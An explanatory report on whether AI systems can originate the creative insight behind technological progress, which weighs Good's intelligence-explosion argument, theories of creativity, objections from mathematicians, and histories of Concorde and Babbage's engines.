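# Can AI systems generate the creative insight that drives technological progress?

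## The question, the argument it belongs to, and the terms

People in computing and philosophy have long asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) can supply the ideas behind new technology, or only carry out ideas that people give it. The answer matters to any field that depends on inventions, such as medicine or manufacturing. It has added importance for AI because AI is also a technology, and a system with good ideas about AI could improve AI itself.

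The classic statement of that possibility is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

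Much of this argument rests on the definition. Good defined the machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, which includes having ideas, so he never had to show that a machine could have any. He did not think the computers of his day had much of that ability. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he credits machines with greater speed and accuracy than man but less imagination.

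Good's argument also treats design as purely intellectual work, with no prototypes to build or parts to wait for. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in the Taipei Times (2026) that the last-invention thesis treats innovation as a "frictionless sprint from idea to impact", when it is closer to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. An AI system might transform early medical research and still yield no medicine if it cannot get through clinical trials, manufacture at scale or win regulatory approval. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other artifacts. Good's definition covers only intelligence, but building the next machine also takes techne.

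A defender of Good can answer that planning a factory or a clinical trial is also intellectual work, so the ultraintelligent machine would do that better too. That is true, and better planning avoids wasted trials, but finding out what side effects a patient develops over a year still takes a year.

### Four premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one to deny. His premises concern levels of intelligence: there will be human-level AI, then AI above the human level, then AI at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. In that version, invention disappears inside the word "intelligence". Following an idea from its origin to its effects gives a different set:

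1. AI can originate inventive ideas, and not only carry out ideas that people give it.
2. Those ideas can become practical technologies without people or the physical world setting the pace.
3. AI is itself one of the technologies that improve in this way.
4. Each round of improvement makes the next round at least as large or as quick.

Good's conclusion needs all four, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

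People who accept premise 1 often argue that nothing rules it out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, finds "no principled reason" why AI could not overtake the best people in domains associated with insight and creativity, much as Ramanujan or Einstein outshone students who could calculate about as well. This claim is about what may one day be possible, so it could be true even if today's systems had no such ability. The comparison also implies that insight is different from skill in calculation. David Thorstad makes a similar point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) against Chalmers, who had remarked that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that plenty of people in Turing's day were cleverer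 than he was, yet far worse at designing intelligent machines, which suggests that intelligence and inventiveness may be separate in machines too.

Premise 2 has a broad version, about technology in general, and a narrow one, about AI software alone. The broad version is hard to defend in full, even for people who take the explosion seriously. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, grant in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Their main concern is the narrow version. A developer can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, whereas better chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion through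 software alone could therefore happen while factories and hospitals kept working at their old speed. Physical constraints would still matter, because experiments need computing hardware and a single training run can take three months or more.

Premise 3 requires a particular kind of inventive ability, so the fact that companies use AI to build AI is not enough to establish it. Chalmers calls a capacity "self-amplifying" if its growth brings a proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that same capacity. Programming is a plausible candidate. Drug design is not an obvious one, because finding excellent drugs does not in itself produce better drug-finding systems.

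Premises 1 and 3 both involve the question of which parts of AI research need new ideas. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) classes tuning, scaling experiments and code optimisation as routine work, which many copies of an AI system can do in parallel. It classes new architectures, training methods and theory as work that needs insight. It argues that this insight comes serially, so extra copies do not help, although a system that thought a hundred times faster than a person could do a year of a person's work on such problems in a few days. This is a prediction from a model and nobody has measured it, but it shows why premise 1 matters to the rest of the argument. If AI systems can do only the routine work, the supply of new ideas still depends on people.

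Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the whole loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The term includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. "Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term for a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues characterize it as years of advances fitting into months or less. A company whose AI systems write most of its code is already an example of recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, though it may be nowhere near an intelligence explosion.

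Premise 4 separates the two, and Good asserted it with the word "unquestionably". Chalmers calls his version the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it might fail. If a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the gains never stop, but together they produce a system only about 21 per cent better than the first.

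Speed matters as well as size. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one loop the generation time. It ranges from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for a better training process, to decades for a successor to the ultraviolet lithography that prints advanced chips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He also expects the fastest loops to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes a system good at research.

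### Insight, evaluators and search

In this report, a creative insight is an idea that is new, useful and not obtainable by routine application of known methods. An invention is an idea for a device, material or process, worked out in enough detail that someone could make it. An idea can be both, but a slightly stronger bracket can be an invention that required no creative insight, and an insight in pure mathematics may never lead to an invention.

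Machines often produce new and useful things with the help of an evaluator, which is a test, simulator or proof checker that scores a candidate without human judgement. With an evaluator, a program can run a generate-and-test search, in which it produces many candidates, scores them and builds on the best. In a search for a faster sorting program, for example, the evaluator runs each candidate on lists of numbers, rejects any that sort wrongly and times the rest. The search keeps the fastest, varies them and repeats. If candidates take little enough compute to produce and score, this can succeed with very little ability to predict which ones will do well.

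How much credit the machine deserves then depends partly on how much the person who wrote the evaluator had already worked out. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) describes this as a limitation of current automated discovery systems, which may rely heavily on evaluation criteria that people supply. Someone also had to decide that sorting was worth speeding up. The skill of choosing which problems and experiments to pursue is called research taste, and no one has a quick, reliable evaluator for it, because it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one.

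### Feasible and practical technology

Authors use "feasible" and "practical" in different ways. Chalmers writes of "practical obstacles" to reaching AI through a self-improving program that existed only in theory, and the doubt is whether this approach would work at all. Ord writes of "practical limits" on how quickly a new generation of faster chips can appear, though nobody doubts that the chips are possible.

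In this report, a feasible technology is one that is physically possible and that someone could build at least once with known or foreseeable means. A practical technology is a feasible one that is also cheap, reliable, manufacturable and maintainable enough for people to prefer it to the alternatives. For example, a kettle that boils a litre of water in five seconds is feasible, since it needs only many ordinary heating elements. But it is impractical because it would draw about 67 kilowatts, more than twenty ordinary kettles combined, and hardly anyone would rewire a house to save two minutes.

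The practical limits of a feasible design are the costs, delays and trade-offs that can keep it from being practical, and many designs in the history of technology never got past them. Exploratory engineering deliberately sets these limits aside and uses known physics to assess whether a future technology could be built, before anyone is able to build it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* gives the example of Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who took a 1980s design for a self-replicating space probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart and worked through the physics. Such a study can make a strong case that a technology is feasible without showing that anyone would ever find it worth making. An AI system that became very good at exploratory engineering would therefore have met premise 1 without yet meeting premise 2.

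### How developers train language models

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models or programs built around one. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of technique in the process, all from text that people have already written.

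Later stages of training, which developers call post-training, make the model useful. One method is to train it on demonstrations by experts. Another, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score comes from an evaluator, such as a set of software tests or a check on the answer to a mathematical problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model trained this way can find solutions that were not in its training text. Developers then surround the finished model with software called a scaffold, which lets it run code, use tools and work through long tasks.

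Chan and colleagues give a reason for the turn towards this method. On current trends, new internet text will appear too slowly after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. Verifiable rewards avoid both problems, but only where an evaluator exists. AI research suits this method fairly well because an AI agent can make a change, run it and observe the result, while in biology the feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. Ord suspects that performance may plateau where there are no verifiable rewards at all. This pattern is awkward for premise 1 because the training is strongest where somebody already knows how to recognise a good answer, and there may be no agreed way to recognise a really new idea.

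### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 is the subject of both theories of creativity, which define what counts as originating an idea, and experiments in which judges rate ideas from AI and from people. Mathematical discoveries are evidence almost only about premise 1, because a proof doesn't have to be manufactured. An engineering design that does well in a simulator is also evidence about premise 1. It becomes evidence about premise 2 when someone builds it and it works, though a single working copy shows only that the design is feasible.

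The broad version of premise 2 needs evidence from late in the process, which comes from the history of earlier technologies and from records of patents, drug trials and products in use. These records lag behind current AI systems. A drug that an AI system proposed this year cannot have finished its trials, so a lack of approved drugs is better evidence about older systems than about current ones. Studies of AI systems doing AI research bear on premise 3, and also on premise 1 if they record who chose the problem. Premise 4 concerns the future, and the evidence for it comes mostly from growth models that researchers fit to past progress.

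The answers may well differ between technologies. AI systems might have excellent ideas about software but few that work in a factory. Premise 2 would then fail for most of technology, but the loop in premise 3 could still run.

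## What theories of creativity say about machines

Much of the vocabulary for arguing about premise 1 comes from Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist. She called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to whoever had it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody had it before. A student who works out unaided that a triangular frame is stiffer than a square one is P-creative, though builders have known it for centuries. Technological progress needs H-creative ideas. The two are hard to tell apart in language models, which are trained on so much text that an idea may look original only because nobody can find its source.

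### Three kinds of creativity

Boden also sorted creative ideas by how they arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone first put wheels on a suitcase. Exploratory creativity searches a "conceptual space", her term for a field's accepted ideas and the rules for building with them. An engineer who finds a lighter truss bridge by rearranging its members is exploring, because the result still obeys the rules of truss design. Transformational creativity changes the rules, making previously unthinkable ideas possible. Electronic engineers once built every circuit by wiring separate components together. With the integrated circuit, they dropped the rule that components are separate objects and could then sensibly plan a circuit with a million transistors.

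Boden regarded all of these as real creativity, not only the last. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, quote her remark that Nobel Prizes go to "ingenious and imaginative problem solving" and not to scientific revolutions. They are harsher on combination, which they call "quasi-creativity" because no new idea lies underneath it. That seems too harsh. Wheels and suitcases both existed for a long time before anyone sold many suitcases with wheels, which suggests that a useful combination can be hard to see.

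The line between exploring and transforming is also less clear than the bridge and circuit examples suggest. Hein and Condat's *Can Machines Design?* (2018) starts from a formal version of Boden's scheme by the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins, in which an exploratory system searches a set of concepts under fixed rules and a transformational system can change the rules or the set. The paper then sketches a "design Gödel machine" with two parts. One part generates designs under the current rules and receives a score for them. The other looks for a proof that a change to the rules would raise the score. When it finds one, it rewrites the first part, and it can rewrite itself in the same way.

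Hein and Condat left even a proof-of-concept version to future work, and such proofs would be extremely hard to find for a real car or spacecraft. But the sketch shows a problem with the definitions, because the part that transforms the rules is also searching, through rules instead of designs. Anyone who holds that machines can search but cannot transform has to explain why searching through rules is different in kind from searching through designs.

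### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Doubt about premise 1 is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. She offered this as a guard against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, in a note reproduced in *Ada Lovelace* (2012). But she expected the engine to help with discovery. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she predicts that arranging mathematics to suit the engine will throw many subjects "into new lights". Presumably the people doing the arranging would have the insight.

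Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had evidence only about the machines she knew, so her remark does not rule out a machine that learns. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage, enough speed and the right program, it could have imitated any digital machine that could originate ideas. Another form of Lovelace's objection is that a machine never does anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work did not grow from what they had been taught, or result from following well-known principles.

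Turing took seriously the complaint that a machine can never surprise anyone. He said machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected a critic to reply that the surprise came from his own mind and the machine deserved no credit for it. His best answer was that the objection persuades people because they assume that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. If that were true, nobody could learn anything from a calculation. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people are still finding new ideas in the game. So a machine that follows orders exactly can still produce something that the person giving the orders could not have produced.

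That refutes Lovelace's objection as a proof, but it leaves open whether machines can have ideas of any depth, as Turing knew. He compared minds to atomic piles. In most minds, an idea produces on average less than one further idea, so the chain dies out. In a few "supercritical" minds, one idea may grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical and admitted he had no convincing argument that it could.

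### Variation and selection

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people make discoveries much as evolution makes organisms, by blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces candidates without knowing which will work, then keeps the ones that do. Blind variation need not be random, since the thinker may go through the candidates in a sensible order. But the process counts as discovery only if the thinker can't already tell which one will succeed.

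Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studied the careers of eminent scientists and artists, developed this into a measure of how creative an idea is:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

All three quantities run from 0 to 1: p is the chance that the thinker would have produced the idea straight away, u is how useful the idea turns out to be, and v is how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. Take a fully useful idea (u = 1) that was unlikely to occur to the thinker (p = 0.1). If the thinker didn't know at all whether it would work, v is 0 and the idea scores 0.9. If the thinker had read in a textbook that it would almost certainly work, v might be 0.9, and the idea would score 0.09. The last factor removes credit for the routine application of known methods, which the definition of creative insight in the previous section also excludes.

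If Campbell was right, generate-and-test search is the same sort of process as human invention, and good inventors would differ from bad ones in how well they choose among the possibilities. An engineer looking for useful combinations in a catalogue of 1,000 components, for example, would have 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and 166,167,000 triples (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6) to choose from. A computer can list them all in moments, but an engineer who spent one minute on each triple, working nonstop, would need about 316 years.

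A rough filter can still leave mostly useless triples. If one triple in a million is useful, there are about 166 useful ones. A quick test that keeps all of them and rejects 99 per cent of the rest passes about 1.66 million triples, of which only one in 10,000 is useful. A simulator that could properly test 1,000 triples a second would get through all 166 million in about two days. Generating combinations is easy, and the scarce skill is choosing among them, which takes judgement unless an accurate evaluator can do it with enough computing time.

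The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that a generator attached to a good evaluator deserves any credit. His undated essay *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, which predates the mathematical results of 2026, compares such systems to a random number generator attached to a program that checks for primes. The pair will find new primes, but nobody would call the random number generator clever. The comparison works because primes are common. Roughly one in 230 numbers of about 100 digits is prime, so random guessing does very well, whereas random strings of characters would almost never make a working sorting program. A generator's credit can therefore be measured, at least roughly, by how much more often its candidates succeed than random ones do.

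Choosing well also requires understanding. In 1945 the engineer Percy Spencer was standing near a magnetron, the part of a radar set that produces microwaves, when a chocolate bar melted in his pocket. He realized he had accidentally run a cooking experiment and went on to invent the microwave oven. Budd and Scarfe compare him with a monkey that types *Hamlet* by chance. The monkey could not do it again, whereas Spencer would have made the same invention if the chocolate had melted on another day. They conclude that an idea originates in a system if the system's way of working reliably produces ideas of that sort. This standard is useful for machines because it doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious or wanted to invent anything.

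The creativity researcher Mark Runco, whose argument Budd and Scarfe discuss, calls the output of AI "pseudo-creativity" because the systems lack intrinsic motivation and do not find their own problems. Budd and Scarfe answer that a jet flies by a very different process from an albatross, yet nobody calls that pseudo-flying. For technology, their answer seems right about motivation, since a turbine blade works equally well whether or not its designer cared about it. It seems weaker about finding problems, because if machines cannot find them, people still have to.

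### How designers enlarge a concept

In the catalogue example, the components and the test were fixed before the search began. Many design theorists think this misdescribes design. Kazakçı (2014) argues in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* that treating design as problem-solving is too narrow, because designers construct objects that did not exist before. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* adds that in a creative situation the goal and the standards of evaluation may not exist at the start either. The designer has to intervene, watch what happens and redefine the problem.

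The most developed account of how designers do this is C-K theory, which the French engineering professors Armand Hatchuel and Benoît Weil devised. K stands for knowledge, the statements a designer already knows to be true or false. C stands for concepts, statements that make sense but that the designer's knowledge can neither confirm nor rule out. Designing starts when someone uses existing knowledge to form a concept, such as "a ferry that meets almost no resistance from the water".

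The designer then adds attributes to the concept. Adding a slimmer hull is a restrictive step, because the designer is choosing among hull shapes that ships are already known to have. Adding "that rides on a cushion of air" is an expansive step, because it lies outside the ordinary idea of a ship. The designer can't tell from existing knowledge whether such a vessel is possible, and so has to find out. In the 1950s the British engineer Christopher Cockerell tested the idea with tin cans, an air blower and a pair of scales. In 1959 a hovercraft crossed the English Channel, and the concept became knowledge. People's idea of a vessel also changed, since it no longer had to float.

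Hein and Condat match Boden's three types to three ways of generating designs in this literature, with transformation corresponding to the expansion of knowledge. Boden's scheme leaves out the fact that a designer who takes an expansive step usually needs information that nobody yet has, and often has to build something to get it. An AI system that could only reason over existing text might propose the cushion of air, but somebody would still have to do the work with the tin cans. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore harder to separate for the most original inventions than for routine ones.

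### The loss-function objection

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on the stability of black holes, gives the most forceful current argument that machines cannot take steps of this kind. Developers train a neural network by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing, and they do it by following the gradient, the direction in which small adjustments reduce the loss fastest. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or evolution, and what the gradient is from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

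1. Present AI systems improve by optimisation towards objectives that people supply.
2. Optimisation can produce unexpected abilities, but only within a prescribed space of possibilities.
3. The great discontinuities in science changed the space, and did not come from moving faster within it.
4. So nobody has yet explained how present methods could produce such a change.
5. An intelligence explosion would need changes of this kind repeatedly and at an increasing rate, so the people who predict one owe an explanation.

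Klainerman's conclusion is about who bears the burden of explanation. He does not claim to have proved that a machine could never produce creative insight, but he expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will remain responsible for improvements in AI that require new ideas.

The orbit of Mercury shows what he means by the gradient. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the orbit was turning about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. In that theory, gravity weakens with the square of distance. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for the difference. This is what a gradient would find, a tiny adjustment to an existing formula that removes the error. It does not lead toward general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, and it later turned out to conflict with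 the motion of the Moon.

Klainerman draws a similar contrast within mathematics. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, which gave algebra a new framework. On this view, an AI system might prove a result like Abel's without being any closer to developing a framework like Galois's.

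Research practice mostly supports his first premise. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. Nearly all the papers study systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator, which the survey calls bounded self-refinement. Very few study systems that also change the criteria for improvement. Chen and colleagues add that a better evaluator would not by itself supply research taste, which includes choosing what is worth evaluating.

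### The claim that language models only interpolate

A related objection is that language models can interpolate but not extrapolate. To interpolate is to estimate a value between known ones, and to extrapolate is to estimate one beyond them. An engineer who has measured a wing's lift at angles up to 10 degrees can draw a curve through the measurements and get a good estimate for 5 degrees, but the same curve may be badly wrong at 20 degrees, where the wing stalls. Critics say that a language model has in effect drawn a very complicated curve through existing text, so it can produce things that lie between what people have written but nothing beyond it.

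Budd and Scarfe argue that the novelty in a model's output is a kind of accident. A network that did perfectly at its training task would reproduce its training text word for word. Real networks are too small for that, so they compress the text, and new sentences appear where the compression is imperfect. Similarly, someone who tried to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory would make enough mistakes to produce a technically original novel. Klainerman adds that the training text contains ideas only after people have put them into words, and leaves out the thinking that produced them.

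The measurements that Budd and Scarfe cite give this limited support. In a 2024 study, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind found that simple rules based on short sequences of words matched 78 per cent of the next-word predictions of a small model trained on children's stories, and 68 per cent for a larger one trained on Wikipedia. Both models were tiny by current standards. Budd and Scarfe also point out that matching a prediction does not explain it, because something still has to select the right rule from nearly 400. Another 2024 study found that text by professional writers was harder to piece together from snippets of existing text than text by language models. This is evidence only about wording, since someone could describe a completely new engine in the stock phrases of a patent application.

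"Interpolation" is also hard to define. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new example almost never lies geometrically between the old ones. By that definition a language model extrapolates nearly all the time, so the critics must mean something looser, perhaps that its output contains no new concepts. The argument from imperfect copying applies only to pretraining, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model no credit for resembling existing text.

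The clearest counterexample is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that is not a language model. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to interpolate between, and still found strategies that were new to experts. AlphaZero is consistent with Klainerman's view, and he cites it himself as a system that improved within a framework designed by people. It also could not apply what it had learned in one game to another. AlphaZero refutes the interpolation objection as a claim about all AI, but it does not refute the loss-function objection.

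### Replies to the objection

Natural selection is a problem for the argument that a fixed objective leads to a fixed set of ideas. It selects organisms only for how well they reproduce, yet it produced brains that invented calculus. A simple objective can evidently produce a system that changes frameworks that were not part of the objective. Klainerman could fairly answer that evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, and that developers may not be able to reproduce this with text and computer chips. That would be a disagreement about the resources needed rather than about what optimisation can do in principle.

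Whether the second premise is true depends on how the "space" is described. General relativity can be written in ordinary text, so it lies within the space of a language model's possible outputs. But an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10 to the power of 1,477 different texts of 1,000 characters, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The premise is false if it means that the model cannot express the theory, but it may well be true if it means that nothing guides the model to it.

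Sometimes an evaluator guides a search to a result its author never thought of. Boden's example against Lovelace was a circuit that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved in 2002. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, so their program varied the connections between transistors and kept whatever gave the best signal. One circuit did well without oscillating. It had become a radio receiver, using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell had specified the signal they wanted but had not considered that a circuit might take it from elsewhere in the room. The circuit was useless as an oscillator anywhere else, which shows why such surprises are often unwelcome.

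Goedecke disputes the contrast between machines and people. He argues that people also have ideas by recombining what they already know, and that nobody can have an idea unconnected with anything they have read or experienced. If Campbell's account also holds for Newton, the great changes of framework came from variation and selection, and people are a working example of what Klainerman wants explained. This is plausible but explains very little, because someone could know that Einstein's mind carried out some kind of search without knowing how to program it.

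### Interestingness as compression progress

The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley thinks explicit objectives get in the way of creativity. His website Picbreeder let visitors "breed" pictures by choosing among variants of an existing one. One line of pictures led to a convincing skull, but the visitors who bred its ancestors were not trying to make one. Someone kept an early picture because it was symmetrical, and the skull later turned out to need that symmetry. Stanley concludes that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely look like the goal, so a search that scores everything by resemblance to the goal throws them away. He recommends searching for whatever is novel and interesting. In Picbreeder, though, people decided what was interesting, and a machine would need some way to compute it.

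Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Hein and Condat single out as a rare theorist of general AI to treat creativity explicitly, proposed one. Suppose a program keeps a record of everything it has observed and tries to store that record in as few bits as possible. When it discovers a regularity, it can store the same record in less space. Schmidhuber defines the interestingness of the observations as the saving:

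interestingness = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

A program might store 1,000 measurements of falling weights at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in all. If it then works out the law of falling bodies, it needs perhaps 200 bits to state the law and 2 bits per measurement for the remaining errors, or 2,200 bits in all, so the discovery saves 17,800 bits. If the program is rewarded for the bits each new discovery saves, a list of coin tosses will earn it nothing, because no law shortens the list. A second set of measurements of falling weights will earn it almost nothing, because it already has the law. The program will therefore look for experiments in which it predicts it will discover new regularities, and will avoid both noise and data it can already compress well.

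A team led by Tim Rocktäschel at Google DeepMind reached a similar definition in 2024, in work that Budd and Scarfe describe. A system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things that are new to the observer and that the observer can learn from. For example, a system that designs aircraft can be open-ended for an aerospace engineer, who finds the designs new and can learn from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which finds the designs new but can't learn from them, or for a superintelligent alien, which could learn from them but would find nothing new.

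Compression progress partly answers Klainerman. It could serve as a loss function for discovering calculus, because Newton's mathematics made it possible to describe planets, tides and cannonballs with the same few laws. But it doesn't supply a gradient, because a half-finished theory may save no bits at all. Until someone had worked out general relativity, it would have looked like a lot of extra mathematics for a small correction to the predicted orbit of Mercury. The measure also leaves out how valuable a discovery is. A program could make steady progress by learning the patterns in a town's car number plates, while a cheap hinge that never sticks might be worth a fortune but teach the program very little. No program with this reward has yet found anything comparable to calculus.

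### What would tell the two sides apart

AI systems will not settle the dispute by solving famous problems, however many they solve, because those problems already exist, along with most of the concepts people use to discuss them. Klainerman accepts that many of the AI-generated proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 are correct, but he still thinks they don't affect his argument.

Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist with whom Klainerman disagrees, made a prediction that offers a better test. He predicted that within a few years AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. A good definition changes what people in a field can think about, as Galois's did. An AI system would pass the test if it introduced a concept without being asked for one, and specialists then adopted it for problems the system had never worked on. This would have to happen repeatedly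 to rule out chance, as with the monkey typing *Hamlet*. The researchers would also have to publish everything the system produced, so that others could check that no person had picked one good concept out of thousands of bad ones. If AI systems settle more and more open questions but the new concepts still come from people, that would favour Klainerman's view.

The engineering equivalent is a design that breaks a rule in the brief and turns out to be justified, such as a hovercraft proposed when the brief asked for a faster hull. The design would have to work when built, since one that breaks the rules of a simulator may only reveal a fault in the simulator.

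Researchers could also train a language model only on text from before 1915, give it the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and see whether it proposes something like Hall's change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity or something like curved space. Far less text survives from that period than developers now use, so a failure might mean only that the model was too weak. A success would need careful checking, because the people asking the questions know the answer and could easily give it away.

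## What the history of technology shows about feasible and practical designs

The hovercraft was a new idea that worked, and for a time it was also practical. Large hovercraft carried cars across the English Channel from 1968 until 2000, when their operator withdrew them in favour of catamarans. Many other good designs were used for less time or never used at all. Their histories bear on premise 2, that ideas from AI can become practical technologies without people or the physical world limiting the speed. They show what held particular designs back and whether a better designer could have helped, though they can't show how fast an AI system would work.

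### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. It first flew in 1969 and met its main technical aim, carrying passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But only British Airways and Air France ever bought it, according to *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), a post on the British government's history blog.

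Development cost far more than the two governments had planned. A written answer in Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, puts the total estimate at £150–170 million when the project began and £1,065 million at the end of 1973. Much of the increase was inflation, but even in 1962 prices the later figure was £575 million, about three and a half times the original. The history blog gives a first estimate of £70 million, but that is closer to the British share alone, which Hansard (1985) puts at £75–85 million.

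The overrun explains why the governments lost money but not why other airlines stayed away, since British and French taxpayers absorbed the development costs (about $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASP's Cost to Soar Beyond SST*). Airlines at one point held 74 options to buy the aircraft, but all except the two national airlines gave theirs up. In *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, Sakade concludes that Concorde was too noisy, cost too much and used too much fuel. Sakade also found in the archives a 1974 memorandum to the British prime minister that listed environmental objections, the new wide-bodied jets and the energy crisis as nearly insurmountable obstacles.

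Together, these problems made Concorde use far more fuel per passenger than the Boeing 747. A wing produces only about half as much lift for the same drag at supersonic speed as at subsonic speed, and Concorde's narrow body held only about 100 people. With every seat full, it flew about 16 passenger-miles per gallon, compared with about 46 for the 747. On a 3,500-mile crossing, Concorde burned roughly 145 more gallons per passenger, so every 10-cent rise in the price of a gallon widened the cost gap by about $15 per passenger. The 1973 oil crisis then drove up fuel prices. The 747 had not yet flown when Britain and France signed their treaty, so the engineers had built Concorde to compete with jets that airlines were about to replace.

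Better designers might have reduced the noise. NASA's experimental X-59, which first flew in 2025, has a very long nose meant to spread out the shock waves, so that people on the ground hear a thump instead of a bang. The extra drag is harder to avoid. A cleverer adviser probably would not have helped the British government either, because it already had good analysis. Sakade reports that in September 1970 the cabinet secretary told ministers that any further spending would be a loss, even on the most favourable assumptions and ignoring what they had already spent. They carried on because the treaty had no exit clause and they did not want a quarrel with France.

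### Babbage's engines

The usual explanation for Charles Babbage's failure to build a computer, that Victorian workshops could not make the parts accurately enough, is wrong, or at least unsupported.

Babbage spent a decade on a simpler machine, Difference Engine No. 1, before he thought of the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose machine that Lovelace wrote about. The Difference Engine would have used 25,000 parts to calculate and print mathematical tables by repeated addition. In 1833 his engineer, Joseph Clement, stopped work in a dispute over compensation for moving his workshop. The Computer History Museum's *A Brief History* puts the government's spending at £17,500, the price of 22 new steam locomotives. The government withdrew from the project in 1842, partly because George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, advised that the engine was "worthless", according to a page from Snow College.

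In 1985 a team at the Science Museum in London, led by the curator Doron Swade, set out to build Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, a later and simpler design with 8,000 parts. The team used modern methods but never exceeded the precision that Babbage could have obtained. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* reports that they finished in 2002 and that the machine works as Babbage intended. Swade (1999), in *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, writes that machine tools from Babbage's time could repeat a part to within one or two thousandths of an inch, and that there is no contemporary evidence that a lack of precision caused Babbage's project to collapse. He points instead to runaway costs, the lack of a budget or delivery date, and Babbage's habit of insulting people whose support he needed.

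A machine that works in a museum can still be impractical. *Even before electronics, computers crashed*, a Christian Science Monitor review of Swade's book, describes a mass of interlocking parts that is "disturbingly prone to breaking and jamming". There was also little demand, and some experts thought the existing tables were accurate enough. A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, built working difference engines in Babbage's lifetime, but the machines brought none of the hoped-for savings and both men died bankrupt.

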